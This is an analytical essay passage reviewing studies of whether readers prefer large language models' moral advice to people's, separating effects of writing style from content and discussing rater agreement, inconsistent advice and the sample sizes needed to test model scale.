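In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, even though the researchers had told the model to be brief. They corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and removed phrases such as "In my opinion". After learning that a chatbot had written half the answers, about 70% of participants said the answers differed in length, and as many mentioned word choice. GPT-4's lead in the ratings was largest on intelligence and rationality, which polished prose conveys easily, and absent on compassion. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to style.

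To see what it would take to test this, suppose that a reader's choice depends on the content and the style of the two answers, and that these effects add up on a log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = c + s$$

Here $P$ is the chance that the reader chooses the model's answer, $c$ is the model's advantage in content and $s$ its advantage in style. A preference of 57% means that $c + s$ is about 0.28, but $c$ could still have any value, including a negative one. Researchers can separate $c$ from $s$ by having someone rewrite the human answers in the model's style without changing their content, which brings $s$ close to zero. If readers still chose the model's answer 55% of the time, $c$ would be about 0.20, and most of the lead would come from content.

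Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 shorten text-davinci-002's answers and add typos until they matched people's answers in length and number of errors. Raters then identified the source less often, and their preference for the model on personal dilemmas disappeared. This is limited evidence that style caused the preference, because the preference for the unedited answers had not been statistically clear either, and shortening an answer can also remove some of its reasons. In the same study, length, typos and the use of "I" affected whether raters thought a person had written an answer, but had almost no measurable effect on whether they agreed with it.

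When GPT-4's style was matched to Appiah's, readers rated its advice about as highly as his, so style can't be the only reason readers rate models highly. But Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together. An example reply may give a model the author's tone without his exact degree of polish. Vague advice also seems to make readers less likely to choose the model. In four dilemmas, people who had read both answers chose the AI less often than people who had seen only the question. In those cases Appiah had said clearly what to do, while the model's advice was more abstract.

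The strongest evidence against a pure style explanation comes from Kilov and colleagues. The people and models answered the same five questions about each scenario, which reduces differences in format. Several models did worse than people on the new scenarios, although none had on the published ones. The models presumably wrote just as fluently about the new scenarios, so readers must have been responding at least partly to content.

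### What a preference can show

The value of blind preferences depends on the quality of the raters' judgments. Kilov and colleagues report that, on average, 72% of raters chose the more popular of two answers. With roughly 12 raters per comparison, random choices would give about 62%, because chance alone usually gives one answer a majority. Raters therefore agreed only moderately about which answers were better, and some of their preferences were probably a matter of taste.

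Readers can also find opposite conclusions convincing. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on the wording of the question. The arguments were well phrased but not particularly deep, and they influenced readers' own verdicts. Either at least one of the contradictory recommendations is mistaken or reasonable people can differ on the question, so a reader's approval does not show that the advice was right.

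Expert judges should be better at spotting a subtle mistake in a fluent answer, but there is little evidence from them so far. Only 11 of the academics and clergy in the pilot study by Meincke and colleagues made direct choices. The statistical interval around their 56% runs from about 34% to 75%, so the result is consistent with a clear preference for either Appiah or GPT-4.

In these studies, readers who didn't know the source found models' moral explanations at least as good as ordinary people's and roughly as useful as one respected columnist's. This makes it unlikely that the models produce obvious nonsense, and it is relevant to whether people will take their advice. But it is weak evidence that a model judges well, because a model that had learned the usual verdicts and reasons, and wrote clearly, would also be rated well.

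These studies also provide little evidence about scale. None compares two sizes of the same model, and the newest model tested is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. In the study by Kilov and colleagues, OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, did not beat GPT-4o on any of the four questions where at least one of them was significantly better than people. Measuring the effect of size would take a large study, because readers' preferences between model and human answers are so small. If readers chose a small model's answers over people's 55% of the time and a larger model's 60% of the time, researchers would need about 1,500 choices for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same readers judged several pairs.
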